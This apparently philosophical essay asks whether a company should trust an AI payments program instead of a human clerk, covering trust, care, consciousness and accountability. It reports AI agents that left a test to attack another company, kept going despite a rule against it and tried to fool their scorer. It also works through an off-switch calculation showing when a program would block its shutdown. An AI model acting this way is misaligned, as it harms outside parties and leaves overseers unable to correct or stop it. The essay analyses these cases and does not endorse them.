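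Part of Ryan's argument depends on the program not being conscious. He holds that if an agent cannot feel anything, it is difficult to say that anything matters to it, so someone's trust cannot motivate it. If the program turned out to have feelings, he would need a different reason for denying it goodwill. His point about responsibility would still hold. In one of his examples, a dog tears up a couch while its owner is at work. The dog presumably has feelings, but the owner can only be disappointed, because the dog is not responsible for what it did.

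Ryan also discusses Herman Tavani's thought experiment about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and the robot refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice. This reason applies less well to AI agents, since nobody wrote code telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and a few agents running on the same models refused to take part. But Ryan's argument requires only that the agents could not answer for what they did, and their varied behaviour does not refute that.

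Hatherley reaches the same conclusion about medicine. He compares a burglar, who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine on Monday as usual, with a patient whose doctor has treated him through fifteen years of chronic illness. When the pain gets worse, the patient trusts the doctor to help. An AI system that diagnoses illness has no goodwill towards the patient and cannot take on the doctor's obligations. Hatherley thinks that saying we trust it is like saying we trust the sun to rise.

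Hatherley argues that if such systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust. He thinks patients would lose a relationship that is valuable in itself and also makes them more willing to seek care and reveal sensitive information. He does not claim that the systems' diagnoses would be worse. A company that automates its payments loses less, because few firms want a deep relationship with whoever matches invoices to orders, although a supplier in difficulty may miss having a person to call.

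The comparison with the sun goes too far. Nobody made the sun for a purpose, and the homeowner has no duty to be out on Monday. A hospital buys a diagnostic system to serve patients, and when it fails, patients can reasonably complain that it did not do what it should have.

### Trust without motives

Philip Nickel's theory allows for that complaint. According to *Making Trust Safe for AI* (Viehoff, 2023), Nickel thinks a hospital trusts a system when it gives the system discretion over something valuable and expects the system to serve its purpose. This means the hospital predicts that the system will do so and also thinks it ought to. If the system fails, the designers are to blame. The payments program easily meets these conditions, since the company lets it decide which invoices to pay and thinks it ought to pay only the valid ones.

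On other theories, trust requires even less. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues describe "simple trust" as relying on something without seeking further information about whether it can do the job. C. Thi Nguyen holds that people trust whatever they rely on if they accept at once, without questioning it, that it will do what they need. They also tend to dismiss doubts about it. In this sense, a climber can trust a rope, and almost everyone trusts the ground.

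On Nguyen's theory, the company trusts the program once it stops questioning whether the program is reliable, just as a shop owner may not have thought about her bookkeeper's honesty for years. This frees people for other work. But trust in this sense is an attitude, so the company can trust a bad program as much as a good one.

These theories also classify some human cases strangely. If Kant's neighbours set their clocks by him without a second thought, then by Nguyen's definition they trusted him, even though Baier chose them as an example of people who didn't. It seems possible, too, to trust someone and still check their work. A shop owner might go through her sister's books every month because the bank requires it, without doubting her sister at all.

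Viehoff treats the dispute as partly a choice about which concept of trust people should use. In 2006, astronomers defined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto because that definition fitted their theories better, and he thinks people could choose a definition of trust in a similar way. He asks how well each candidate distinguishes trust from reliance, explains why trusting can be rational, accounts for how people feel when trust fails, and makes sense of distrust. He concludes that either kind of definition would work if everyone used the word the same way and knew that everyone did.

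His treatment of betrayal is the least convincing part of his argument. He points out that a student who misses an online appointment causes mild annoyance rather than a sense of betrayal, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. He suggests that both cases involve the sudden reversal of an expectation. But a clerk who has been paying a cousin's fake firm owes the company an explanation and its money back, even if the company half expected the theft, whereas the violinist can't demand anything from the bow.

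People use the word "trust" in different ways. Ryan worries that people who talk of trusting a machine will credit it with abilities it lacks and overlook the company behind it. Viehoff answers that reserving the word for people has a drawback too, because distrust would then also apply only to people, and users would lose a natural way of objecting to a machine. A bookkeeper who says "I don't trust this program" usually means that it falls short of what it should be, not just that she has decided against using it. The loss seems small, however, because she can still call the program unreliable or say that she distrusts the vendor.

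### Trust in the makers

People who say they trust a machine may mean that they trust whoever made it. Ryan accepts that this kind of trust is possible. He argues that users of the auction site eBay rely on the website and its software, and trust only the company and the people who run it. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had proposed that trust can be placed in a whole network of people and machines, because people already trust a hospital or a city without thinking of particular individuals. Ryan replies that even a complicated network consists of people and organisations one can trust and machines one can only rely on.

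This is a natural way to understand a company that says it trusts its payments program. The vendor has signed a contract and wants the company to renew it, so the vendor can meet both Hawley's condition and Hardin's. But even an honest vendor may not know what its program will do. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its agents to leave their test and attack another company. So the company still needs evidence about the program itself, regardless of who should answer for any damage the program causes.

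### What depends on the word

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, but argue that it doesn't have to be. For them, trusting someone means expecting that person to do the right thing for the right reasons, and a machine cannot recognise reasons as right. They think reliability is enough if it means consistent competence. A system is reliable in this sense if it has performed well, will continue to do so, and would also do so in relevant situations that have not come up.

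Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores telephone reports of child mistreatment. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and below it a staff member decides whether to investigate, using the score as one piece of evidence. Users interviewed by other researchers complained that the score seemed to change at random when they reran the tool with no obvious change in the inputs. Simulating concern for children would not have solved this problem. Dorsch and Deroy recommend telling users how reliable a system is, and cite evidence that this helps people judge how much to rely on it.

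The proposal covers only systems trained on data for which the right answers are known. A payments program fits this only partly, because the company never discovers some of the forgeries it has paid. Situations that have not yet come up are also a problem. For an AI agent, these include a task that it cannot complete honestly and a chance to falsify its own records. The company could stage such situations, but the program might detect that it was being tested.

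The company cannot test a clerk in every situation either, so it relies partly on beliefs about the clerk's motives. If the clerk once reported an overpayment that nobody else would have noticed, the company has some idea of how the clerk would act in a situation it never thought of. A program's conduct might support a similar inference if the company knew what goals had produced it. But the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests also behaved well until its surroundings changed. The theories that stress motives therefore have practical importance for an employer.

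Whether a company says it trusts the program does not affect how many bad payments the program makes. Two companies with the same program and the same checks can expect the same losses.

The difference between trust and reliance affects how a company should treat its workers. A clerk who learns that the company trusts its staff may try harder to deserve that trust, and one who finds out that a manager distrusts them for no good reason will probably feel hurt or angry. The company can check every payment the program makes without insulting it, which is an advantage even if the program is no more honest than the clerk.

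### How people treat machines they rely on

If Ryan's worry is justified, one might expect people who think a chatbot has feelings to rely on it more. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested something close to this with 410 adults in the United States. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

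About 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and the median rating was 6. When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT did not take more of its advice. The correlation was −0.10, so attributed consciousness accounted for about 1% of the variation in advice-taking. There was strong evidence against a positive relationship but no convincing evidence of a negative one. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, took more of its advice. Those who credited it with more emotions, such as happiness and fear, took slightly less.

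Stated trust followed a different pattern. At the end of the study, participants reported how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general, and those who attributed more consciousness to it reported more trust (r = 0.25). Participants who reported more trust also took more advice (r = 0.41). This is compatible with the other results because a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in advice-taking, so people can report trust for one reason and take advice for another. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has feelings may find it sympathetic and say that she trusts it, but doubt that sympathy helps it answer a question about the population of Colombia. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so as a worse source of facts.

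The researchers matched each participant with one of ten people who had answered the questions earlier, and presented that person's choices as ChatGPT's advice. This let them control the accuracy and format of the advice. It also means the study measured how people respond to ChatGPT's name and to their own beliefs about it, not to its actual answers or manner. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and the participants' own first answers 62.7%, so following it brought no overall improvement. Participants who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to accept it.

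The researchers note that attributed emotions might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. They did not try to change anyone's beliefs, so the correlations cannot show what effect doing so would have. Still, a company that wants its staff to check the payments program carefully should probably worry more about whether they overrate its intelligence than about whether they think it has feelings.

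Other people also have to decide how to treat the program. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play economic games with either another person or an AI partner. In several of these games, both players do fairly well if they cooperate, but a player can do better by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. Across nine experiments, participants expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they cooperated less with it and exploited it more. Fear of being cheated therefore cannot explain the difference. A 2025 comparison by some of the same researchers found this pattern in the United States but not in Japan, where participants treated people and machines about equally.

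A supplier who would hesitate to send an inflated bill to a familiar clerk might therefore feel free to send one to a program. The games involved small sums and no lasting relationships, so they cannot show how often this would happen. But the argument for the program is only about the worker's temptations, and replacing the clerk could increase the temptations of everyone who deals with the company.

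Research on AI managers suggests that people's trust depends on the task. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Min Kyung Lee, 2018) compared people's reactions to management decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. Participants found the two equally fair and trustworthy for assigning and scheduling work. They trusted the algorithm less and thought it less fair for hiring and evaluating people, partly because they believed it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgments. Approving invoices is closer to scheduling than to hiring, so employees might accept a program in that job fairly easily.

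This may also help explain the lower trust in AI managers reported in the HKUST Business Review. A manager's benevolence matters much more to someone who wants a promotion or needs a week off than to someone waiting for a correct payment. However, Lee's participants judged imagined decisions, and people who say they distrust an algorithm may still follow its instructions.

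## Care and shared motives

One argument against the program is that it shares no motives with the company and has never hoped that the company stays solvent or that a supplier can pay its staff. Several neuroscientists and philosophers go further and argue that anyone whose decisions affect other people needs to care about those people, and that only a conscious being can care.

### Three arguments that care needs consciousness

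Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist, made the bluntest version of the argument in a 2023 essay for the Wall Street Journal, which Futurism reported on.

1. Humans treat each other well because evolution gave them tools for doing so, and consciousness is one of those tools.
2. A being without consciousness lacks the tools, so it is a sociopath.
3. Chatbots are not conscious.
4. So a chatbot with the power to make important decisions would be very dangerous.

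Graziano's remedy is to make machines conscious. PRISM's summary of a later interview, *Michael Graziano*, reports that he still considers conscious AI safer than "zombie AI". On his theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and people experience this model as consciousness. He wants machines to have models of themselves and of other minds.

Someone who thinks there is more to experience than a self-model could follow this engineering advice and still doubt that the machine would feel anything. If the machine then behaved better, the models would be enough to explain the improvement, whether or not it felt anything. Understanding other minds also doesn't make anyone kind. A con artist could easily pass the test for consciousness that Graziano suggested, which checks whether a computer can tell if it is talking to a person or to another computer.

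Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that a machine also needs something like a vulnerable body. Current work on artificial empathy, they say, copies the thinking part of empathy and leaves out the feeling. A customer-service program, for example, can detect that a customer is upset and produce a sympathetic reply. Sociopaths learn to do the same, and it doesn't stop them from hurting people. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that a machine will be safe only if it is vulnerable itself and has the emotional part of empathy too.

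One of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had already sketched such a machine with Kingson Man in 2019. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable writes that programmers would designate some internal variables as the machine's "health" and have it keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio wants the machine to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

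Vulnerability can't be enough to make a machine care about people, because sociopaths are vulnerable too. Engineers would also have to connect the machine's health to other people's. *Artificial consciousness* describes a design by the roboticist Minoru Asada that attempts this. It includes a model of the nerves involved in pain and a simulated mirror system that lets the robot pick up other people's emotions. But it is unclear what feeling adds once the connection is made. If a payments program's "health" falls whenever a valid invoice goes unpaid, the program has a functional goal of paying suppliers and will pursue it whether or not it feels pain when its health falls.

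In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) makes a different kind of argument, which is more about what machines are than about how they will behave.

1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and is answerable to others for what it does.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it means to hurt or help someone, which takes some experience of pain and pleasure.
3. Algorithms have no such experience.
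4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries. She thinks the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like. She does not think sympathy requires experience of every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other kinds of pain feel like.

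*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) rejects the second line of argument. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, but people can still understand why hurting one is wrong. A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough to work out one's obligations. The being could also want others to be well off, since lacking conscious experience doesn't restrict it to selfish desires.

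Véliz could reply that everybody who worries about octopuses has felt pain of some kind. Semler concedes that the claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But Semler thinks Véliz's side still has to explain why a little experience of pain should make so much difference to understanding other harms.

Semler's view is more convincing in the case of a payments office. If the company pays a small supplier two months late, the supplier may miss its own payroll and lose staff. A clerk understands this by knowing how small businesses work, and remembering a burnt hand would not help much. Feelings more plausibly motivate the clerk to do something about it. Whether anything else could provide that motivation depends partly on how machines work, so reflecting on human feelings won't settle the question.

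### Is the machine like a sociopath?

*“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) examines the comparison in detail. (Psychologists mostly use "psychopath" where the other writers use "sociopath".) Psychopaths can read other people's emotions well enough to manipulate them but have trouble sharing them. When researchers asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some psychopaths answered that it was not socially acceptable, as if it were a breach of etiquette. Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew many emotions only through words and reading. A language model that feels nothing would know emotions in much the same way.

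A psychopathic clerk steals because he wants the money and doesn't care who loses it. The argument for trusting an unconscious machine assumes that it doesn't want the money. A machine that cared about nobody and wanted nothing would not be sociopathic in the way the clerk is, because it would have no motive to steal.

Nerantzi avoids this problem by treating psychopaths and AI agents alike as calculating what serves their own interest. For an AI agent, this interest is the goal that somebody assigned to it, which stretches the word "interest" too far. A program that ruins a supplier to meet the company's month-end target has done something terrible, but not for its own benefit. The comparison still describes an agent that has a goal and feels no inhibition about how to reach it. The Hugging Face agents fit that description, since they noted that their attack was out of bounds and carried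 on. But calling them sociopaths also suggests that they are selfish, which the evidence doesn't support.

The machine could be worse than a human sociopath in one respect, because sociopaths, as Crable points out, at least fear repercussions for themselves. A company can keep a callous clerk fairly honest with audits and the threat of prison, but punishment can't frighten a program that minds nothing. Threatening to shut it down might only lead it to avoid detection, since it can't reach its goal while it is off.

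Some of Damasio's own evidence counts against the comparison. One of his patients, a businessman he called Elliott, lost most of his emotions after a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliott took foolish risks and could hardly choose a time for a doctor's appointment, rather than becoming ruthlessly calculating. Damasio suspected that without feeling, Elliott could not assign different values to his options.

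If an AI agent feels nothing, something other than feeling must determine how it ranks options, and its training is the obvious candidate. Training might then also lead it to put a supplier's hardship ahead of a deadline. Studies of psychopaths and of patients like Elliott show what happens when a mind that normally uses feelings has to do without them, so they are weak evidence about a system that never used feelings.

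Caring can also make a clerk less honest. A clerk who pays inflated bills to save a cousin's failing business may be acting out of love. People sympathize more easily with those close to them, and they tire of sympathizing. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) reports informal tests in which ChatGPT showed neither tendency, although the tests covered only the sympathy it expressed in text. The company needs a clerk who gives the right weight to everyone a payment affects, including suppliers the clerk has never met. Warm feelings don't guarantee that, and a kind clerk may share fewer of the company's motives than a cold one.

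### Caring conduct

Perhaps the company needs only a program that behaves as a caring clerk would. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. This description does not require feeling. Seven responses to a survey in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* even asked for robots that understand human feelings but have none of their own.

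Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects that trying to build ethics into machines misunderstands what ethics is. He may be right, but a supplier that gets its money in time to pay its staff is no worse off if the program that paid it lacks the proper relationship to morality.

Developers already train models to notice harm, object and refuse. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to act like a highly ethical professional, who follows an employer's reasonable instructions but won't harm or deceive outsiders on the employer's behalf. Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector, even if the request comes from Anthropic, but it should refuse openly rather than pass off deliberately poor work as its best.

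Anthropic also says that when a long task hits an obstacle, Claude should be suspicious of any reasoning that would let it finish by deciding that a safeguard doesn't apply. Claude may simply report that it can't do the task as specified. A payments program needs this guidance when a purchase order is missing on the last afternoon of the month.

There are limits to what such a program would do for the company. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because it doubts that Claude's judgment is good enough. If the finance director is stealing and nobody else supervises the program, it can refuse to help him, but it won't go to the police as a human clerk could.

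In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors make the narrower proposal that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their principals order them to. They fear "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their principals and will commit crimes for them. Human employees who refuse to take part in crimes are an important check on lawless employers, and that check disappears if obedient machines replace them. This fear is reasonable, given that GPT-4 carried out dishonest orders in the dice experiments.

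A program that follows the law would not forge a purchase order or pay a supplier that doesn't exist. It might still pay every small supplier on the last day the contract allows, which is usually legal but hard on them. Obeying the law is therefore much less than caring, but it gives the company a written standard that the company did not invent for its own convenience.

The constitution and the law-following proposal set out how programs should behave, but their actual behavior is less encouraging. The Hugging Face agents had an explicit rule and looked for ways around it. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, has been testing how easily chatbots take on the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. She told Crable that a little prompting was enough, and that the chatbots often developed darker traits than she had asked for. When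 she prompted them to be especially caring, they became only neutral. These are early results without published figures, and a chatbot playing a part is not the same as an agent doing a job. But if the results hold up, a user can remove a model's trained kindness more easily than add to it.

### An invoice that nobody planned for

Goodwill is supposed to be most useful in situations that no contract or rulebook covers. Suppose the company pays a contractor 400 a month to test the fire alarms in its warehouse. This month's invoice matches the order, and the warehouse manager has signed for the work. But the contractor has attached the engineer's timesheet by mistake, and it records him at another customer's site, two hours away, on the day of the test. The attachments to the previous five invoices show the same thing.

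The payment instructions don't mention timesheets, and the three documents the clerk has to compare all agree. If the contractor is cheating, the company has lost 2,000 and is about to lose another 400. But it is also possible that nobody has tested the alarms for six months while forty people worked in the building.

A clerk who cares about the people in the warehouse will phone someone that afternoon, while one who cares only about the company's money will hold the payment and write to the contractor, who may take two weeks to answer. A program trained to detect and refuse fraud might do the same. It would have protected the 400 and followed its instructions, but the people in the warehouse would be no safer.

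Véliz's argument predicts this sort of failure. She thinks instructions can at best stand in for moral reasons, and that they will fail in situations the programmer did not expect. For example, a robot with a rule against making people cry would not vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but other unexpected cases will come up. Jonas Kaplan, another of the scientists who want vulnerable machines, told Crable that a model flexible enough to do good things nobody anticipated can also do bad things nobody anticipated.

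The prediction is less convincing for a language model than for a program that follows a list of rules. A model that has read thousands of accident reports can connect a missed alarm test with the risk to people in the building, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Semler makes a similar point in reply to philosophers who think machines can't make moral judgments because no rulebook can capture morality. If they are right about rulebooks, the problem is how people program machines, not that machines lack consciousness.

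The greater danger is that the program will recognize the connection and do nothing. A payments program could decide that fire alarms are another department's responsibility, much as some of the Hugging Face agents decided that reporting the attack was not their task.

A human clerk could decide that too. Many clerks would never open the timesheet, especially after dozens of invoices, whereas the program can read every attachment. The company may therefore have to choose between a program that would notice the problem but might not act on it and a person who would act if they noticed it.

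The company can find out more about the program than about the person. For example, it can give the program the alarm invoice and then an invoice for carpet cleaning that is otherwise identical, with the same discrepancy in the timesheet. If the program handles both in the same way, it is probably responding to the paperwork. If it only queries the carpets but immediately reports the alarms to someone who can have them tested, it is responding to the danger. The company can repeat the test with other hazards to see how far the pattern extends. It can only stage hazards that someone has thought of, and the program may detect that it is being tested, but the results are still better evidence than an interview with a clerk.

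The company could also leave such judgments to a human supervisor. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* discusses this as a way to fill the "empathy gap" and warns that people working with an AI system have used it as a scapegoat. A simpler problem in the alarm case is that the supervisor can only worry about the warehouse if the program passes the timesheet on.

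### Giving a machine something to lose

If a vulnerable machine of the kind Damasio and his colleagues propose had real feelings, it might phone the warehouse because the thought of a fire there distressed it. But it would also have feelings about what happened to itself, including how the company treated it. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio expect a machine that senses its own vulnerability to act to minimise threats to its existence. Replacing the program at the end of the year would be such a threat.

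The earlier example of the off switch shows how this could matter. With a 10% chance of shutdown and a penalty for interfering, leaving the switch alone was worth 91.5 points on average and blocking it 85. Now suppose that the program also dreads shutdown, and that the experience would cost it *s* points. Leaving the switch alone is then worth

91.5 − 0.1*s*,

while blocking it is still worth 85. The program will block the shutdown if *s* is more than 65.

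The company could respond with a larger penalty, but a better successor would no longer remove the program's reason to resist, because the program now dreads shutdown itself.

Feeling and the will to survive may be hard to separate. In Nautilus, Anil Seth argues that consciousness is rooted in the drive of living things to stay alive, although he admits he may be wrong. Others have discussed building systems that are conscious but hardly suffer, in states like those of Buddhist meditation. Such a machine would be easier to live with. But Damasio's machine is supposed to avoid harming people by treating their harm as its own, and that may not work if harm to itself no longer bothers it.

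If the program had feelings about what happened to it, that would also change what the company may do to it. The company can run an unfeeling program all night, read everything it writes, retrain it or delete it. Véliz points out that nobody needs an algorithm's permission to modify or end it, because it doesn't care about its own existence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would be less sure, because they think a program might have interests without experiences. But Novelli notes in *Psychopathic Killer Robots! A Pragmatic Approach to AI Ethics* that many moral theories would give moral standing to a machine that had experiences. Deleting it at the end of a contract might then be a serious wrong.

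The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people should avoid getting into this position. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that robots should be servants that people own, and that it would be wrong to build robots to which people had obligations. Since people choose what robots are like, she argued, they can and should make robots that are not persons. Despite the title, she was not defending the enslavement of anyone. On her view, the payments program's lack of feeling is a moral advantage, whether or not it helps the company financially.

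If designers gave the program feelings that suit the job, its interests would hardly ever conflict with the company's. It could love matching invoices, worry about the people in the warehouse and not mind deletion. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to creating such contented servants. They argue that if a machine deserves as much moral consideration as a human being, its designers should give it a proper sense of its own worth. For example, they are uncomfortable with designing a conscious space probe to be delighted to die on a mission to the sun.

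Their argument is about machines with the moral standing of a person. The company might owe much less to a payments program with a few faint feelings, and it is harder to see what would be wrong with making that program enjoy its work. But the company would have trouble finding out which kind of program it had. Schwitzgebel describes theories of consciousness with widely different implications for machines. On one of them, some current systems are already slightly conscious. A company that installed Damasio's "health" variables in a program could not tell whether the program suffered when they fell. *Artificial consciousness* mentions a proposal to halt research on conscious machines until 2050 because such machines might suffer.

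The same uncertainty applies to programs that nobody designed to feel. If the payments program is already conscious, contrary to the stipulation, the company may be wronging it now and would still not know whether it cares about anyone. Véliz thinks that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, since psychopaths feel pain and pleasure too.

Employers can hire workers who have feelings about what happens to them without wronging them, because people can agree to the work, negotiate their pay and leave. A program with such feelings might be entitled to similar choices. The company would then have to ask again what its clerk wanted for itself and what it would take to keep that from interfering with the work. It had considered using a program largely to avoid those questions.

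## Accountability

Suppose a forger poses as a supplier and writes to the payments program that the supplier has changed banks. The program updates the account number and sends the forger 10,000 that the company owed the supplier. The supplier waits two months for its money and misses its own payroll. If a human clerk had done this, the company could have demanded an explanation and penalized the clerk, and a clerk who has to expect both is accountable.

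People want accountability because the prospect of a penalty deters careless or dishonest conduct, compensation makes up the loss, and the injured party can address someone who understands why what happened was wrong. One person rarely provides all of this. A clerk who misdirects a payment of 10,000 can apologise to the supplier but may be unable to repay the money, so the employer pays. A company that replaces the clerk with a program therefore has to ask separately what happens to deterrence, compensation and the apology.

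### Paying and apologising

The supplier can meet its payroll with money from any source, so it can be compensated even if whatever caused the loss has no feelings. The program owns nothing, but most clerks couldn't cover a large loss either. The law in many countries already makes employers pay for harm their staff do to outsiders in the course of their work, and the company could also set aside a fund or buy insurance for the program's mistakes. Replacing the clerk with the program therefore makes the supplier's chance of compensation very little worse, provided that the company is solvent and the law treats the program's mistakes as the company's.

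The apology is harder to replace. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher Peter Strawson argued that resentment responds to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that other people show us. Gary Watson later described blame as a kind of moral communication, which makes sense only if the other party can understand it. The supplier's owner wants somebody to understand that her staff went unpaid and to sincerely admit that this was wrong.

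The program could write the owner an accurate account of what it did and a well-phrased apology. Whether it would understand what it was apologising for depends on whether moral understanding requires some experience of pain, which Véliz and Semler dispute. Even if Semler is right that it doesn't, and the program does understand, an apology normally expresses regret, which a program without feelings cannot have. An apology also normally includes a promise to do better, and whether the program does better depends mostly on the vendor. If the program turned out to be conscious, it might be able to regret what it did, and the owner would have someone to address, but she would still need the company to pay her and the vendor to improve the program.

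### Deterring the clerk and deterring the owner

Economists usually model deterrence by comparing the gain from misconduct with the penalty that a person can expect. Suppose a clerk gains *g* from misconduct, the company discovers it with probability *p*, and the clerk then suffers a sanction worth *s*. A clerk who cares only about money stays honest if

*p* × *s* > *g*.

A clerk whose job is worth 30,000 more than the alternative has a reason to refuse any smaller theft if the company is certain to find out. If the company discovers one theft in twenty, the expected loss is 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500, so the clerk would turn down 1,000 but take 2,000. Doubling the chance of discovery raises the threshold to 3,000. The threat of prison raises it further, and conscience keeps many people honest even when nobody would find out.

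A program that earns, owns and feels nothing seems to have nothing to lose. Its *s* is then zero, and so is *p* × *s*, however often the company audits it.

This is nearly right, but a sanction doesn't have to hurt to work. In the off-switch example, a 10-point deduction was enough to make an unfeeling program leave the switch alone. A threat can influence any system that pursues a goal and foresees that the sanction would make the goal harder to reach. But the system may not respond by following the rules. The prospect of failing their test led the Hugging Face agents to look for ways to fool the scorer.

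There is also little point in threatening something that one can change directly. An employer threatens to dismiss a clerk because it cannot reset the clerk's priorities. The vendor can retrain the program, and the company can rewrite its instructions or restrict its access to the bank. These methods may fail, but a threat would rely on the same uncertain knowledge of the program's goals.

Deterrence has to work on the people who build, buy and run the program. Suppose the owner could add a check that costs 50 a year and cuts the risk of a 10,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, twice what it costs. An owner who bears the whole loss will pay for it, but one who bears only 40% saves just 40 and will not. The owner has to bear at least half the loss to save as much as the check costs.

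Owners often bear less than the full loss. A vendor's contract may cap its liability, or the victims may never find out what went wrong. An owner may also be too poor to pay. If a firm with assets of 4,000 causes a loss of 10,000, it can pay for at most 40% of the damage.

If the remaining loss falls on a customer, the vendor and the customer may be able to solve the problem by contract. Suppose the vendor bears 40% and the company that uses the program bears 60%. Adding the check would leave the vendor 10 worse off and the company 60 better off, so both gain if the company pays the vendor between 10 and 60 to add it. But the company has to know that the check exists and be able to confirm that the vendor has added it. If the remaining 60% falls on suppliers instead, a bargain is much less likely, because they have no contract with the vendor and may not know that the vendor exists.

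### The responsibility gap

Liability can only encourage precautions that somebody could have thought of. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could have thought of a precaution. People are responsible for an ordinary machine because they can know and control what it will do. A learning machine's behaviour comes to depend on what it has learned, so its designer gives up some of that control, and neither the designer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them. He called the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by a machine for which no person seems fairly answerable. In his view, society must either give up such machines or find a way to live with the gap.

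Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Sparrow thought that the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to blame the programmers or the officer. He also thought the machine could not be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons in war would be wrong.

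The misdirected payment fits the same pattern. The vendor said the program makes occasional mistakes, the company followed the vendor's instructions, and the program cannot suffer.

One reply is that people can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, and that unpredictability is a reason to blame the keeper. A vendor that cannot predict what its program will do usually knows this and decides to sell the program anyway. This reply seems right for many of the cases people worry about. Before July 2026, a developer might have claimed that nobody could expect agents to leave a test and attack another company, but no developer can claim that now.

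A machine can make a mistake even when everyone responsible for it took proper care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered Sparrow in 2016 by comparing autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which society accepts some rate of failure. Suppose a company's payment program misdirects one payment in 100,000, a much lower rate than any clerk achieves, and further checks would cost more than they save. If the company makes 100,000 payments a year, it should expect about one such mistake annually. Someone should compensate the unpaid supplier, and the company can arrange this in advance. But perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may deserve blame when a well-tested medicine harms one patient in 100,000.

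Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, some of which people can extend to machines. They can look for the source of a failure in a machine and then correct or restrict that machine. This is true, but correcting a program does little for a supplier who wants someone to admit they wronged her.

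In 2016, John Danaher called the remaining problem a retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people want to punish a wrongdoer who deserves it, and compensation from a blameless company does not satisfy them. He warned that they may then punish someone who doesn't deserve it. A responsibility gap in this narrower sense can exist even when liability is complete, because a company can owe the supplier 10,000 for a payment that was nobody's fault.

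### Corporations feel nothing either

People hire corporations to store their money and build their bridges, and courts fine corporations that do wrong. Yet if mattering requires experience, nothing that happens to a corporation matters to it. This is a problem for the argument that the program shouldn't be trusted because nobody can hold it to account when nothing that happens to it matters to it.

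In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a corporation can be fit to be held responsible in its own right. It has to face a choice between right and wrong, be able to understand and judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. Feelings are not among these conditions. Pettit uses the 1987 Herald of Free Enterprise disaster to show what goes wrong if the law can blame only individuals. The ferry capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the criminal courts convicted no one of manslaughter. Pettit argues that each person's fault in such a case may be small, and that managers could arrange their business so that no individual is ever seriously at fault.

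A payments program might meet List and Pettit's conditions too. It chooses between paying and querying an invoice, it can compare the reasons for each, and its choice determines what happens. If it does meet them, the program is a fit candidate for blame, but blaming it would achieve very little.

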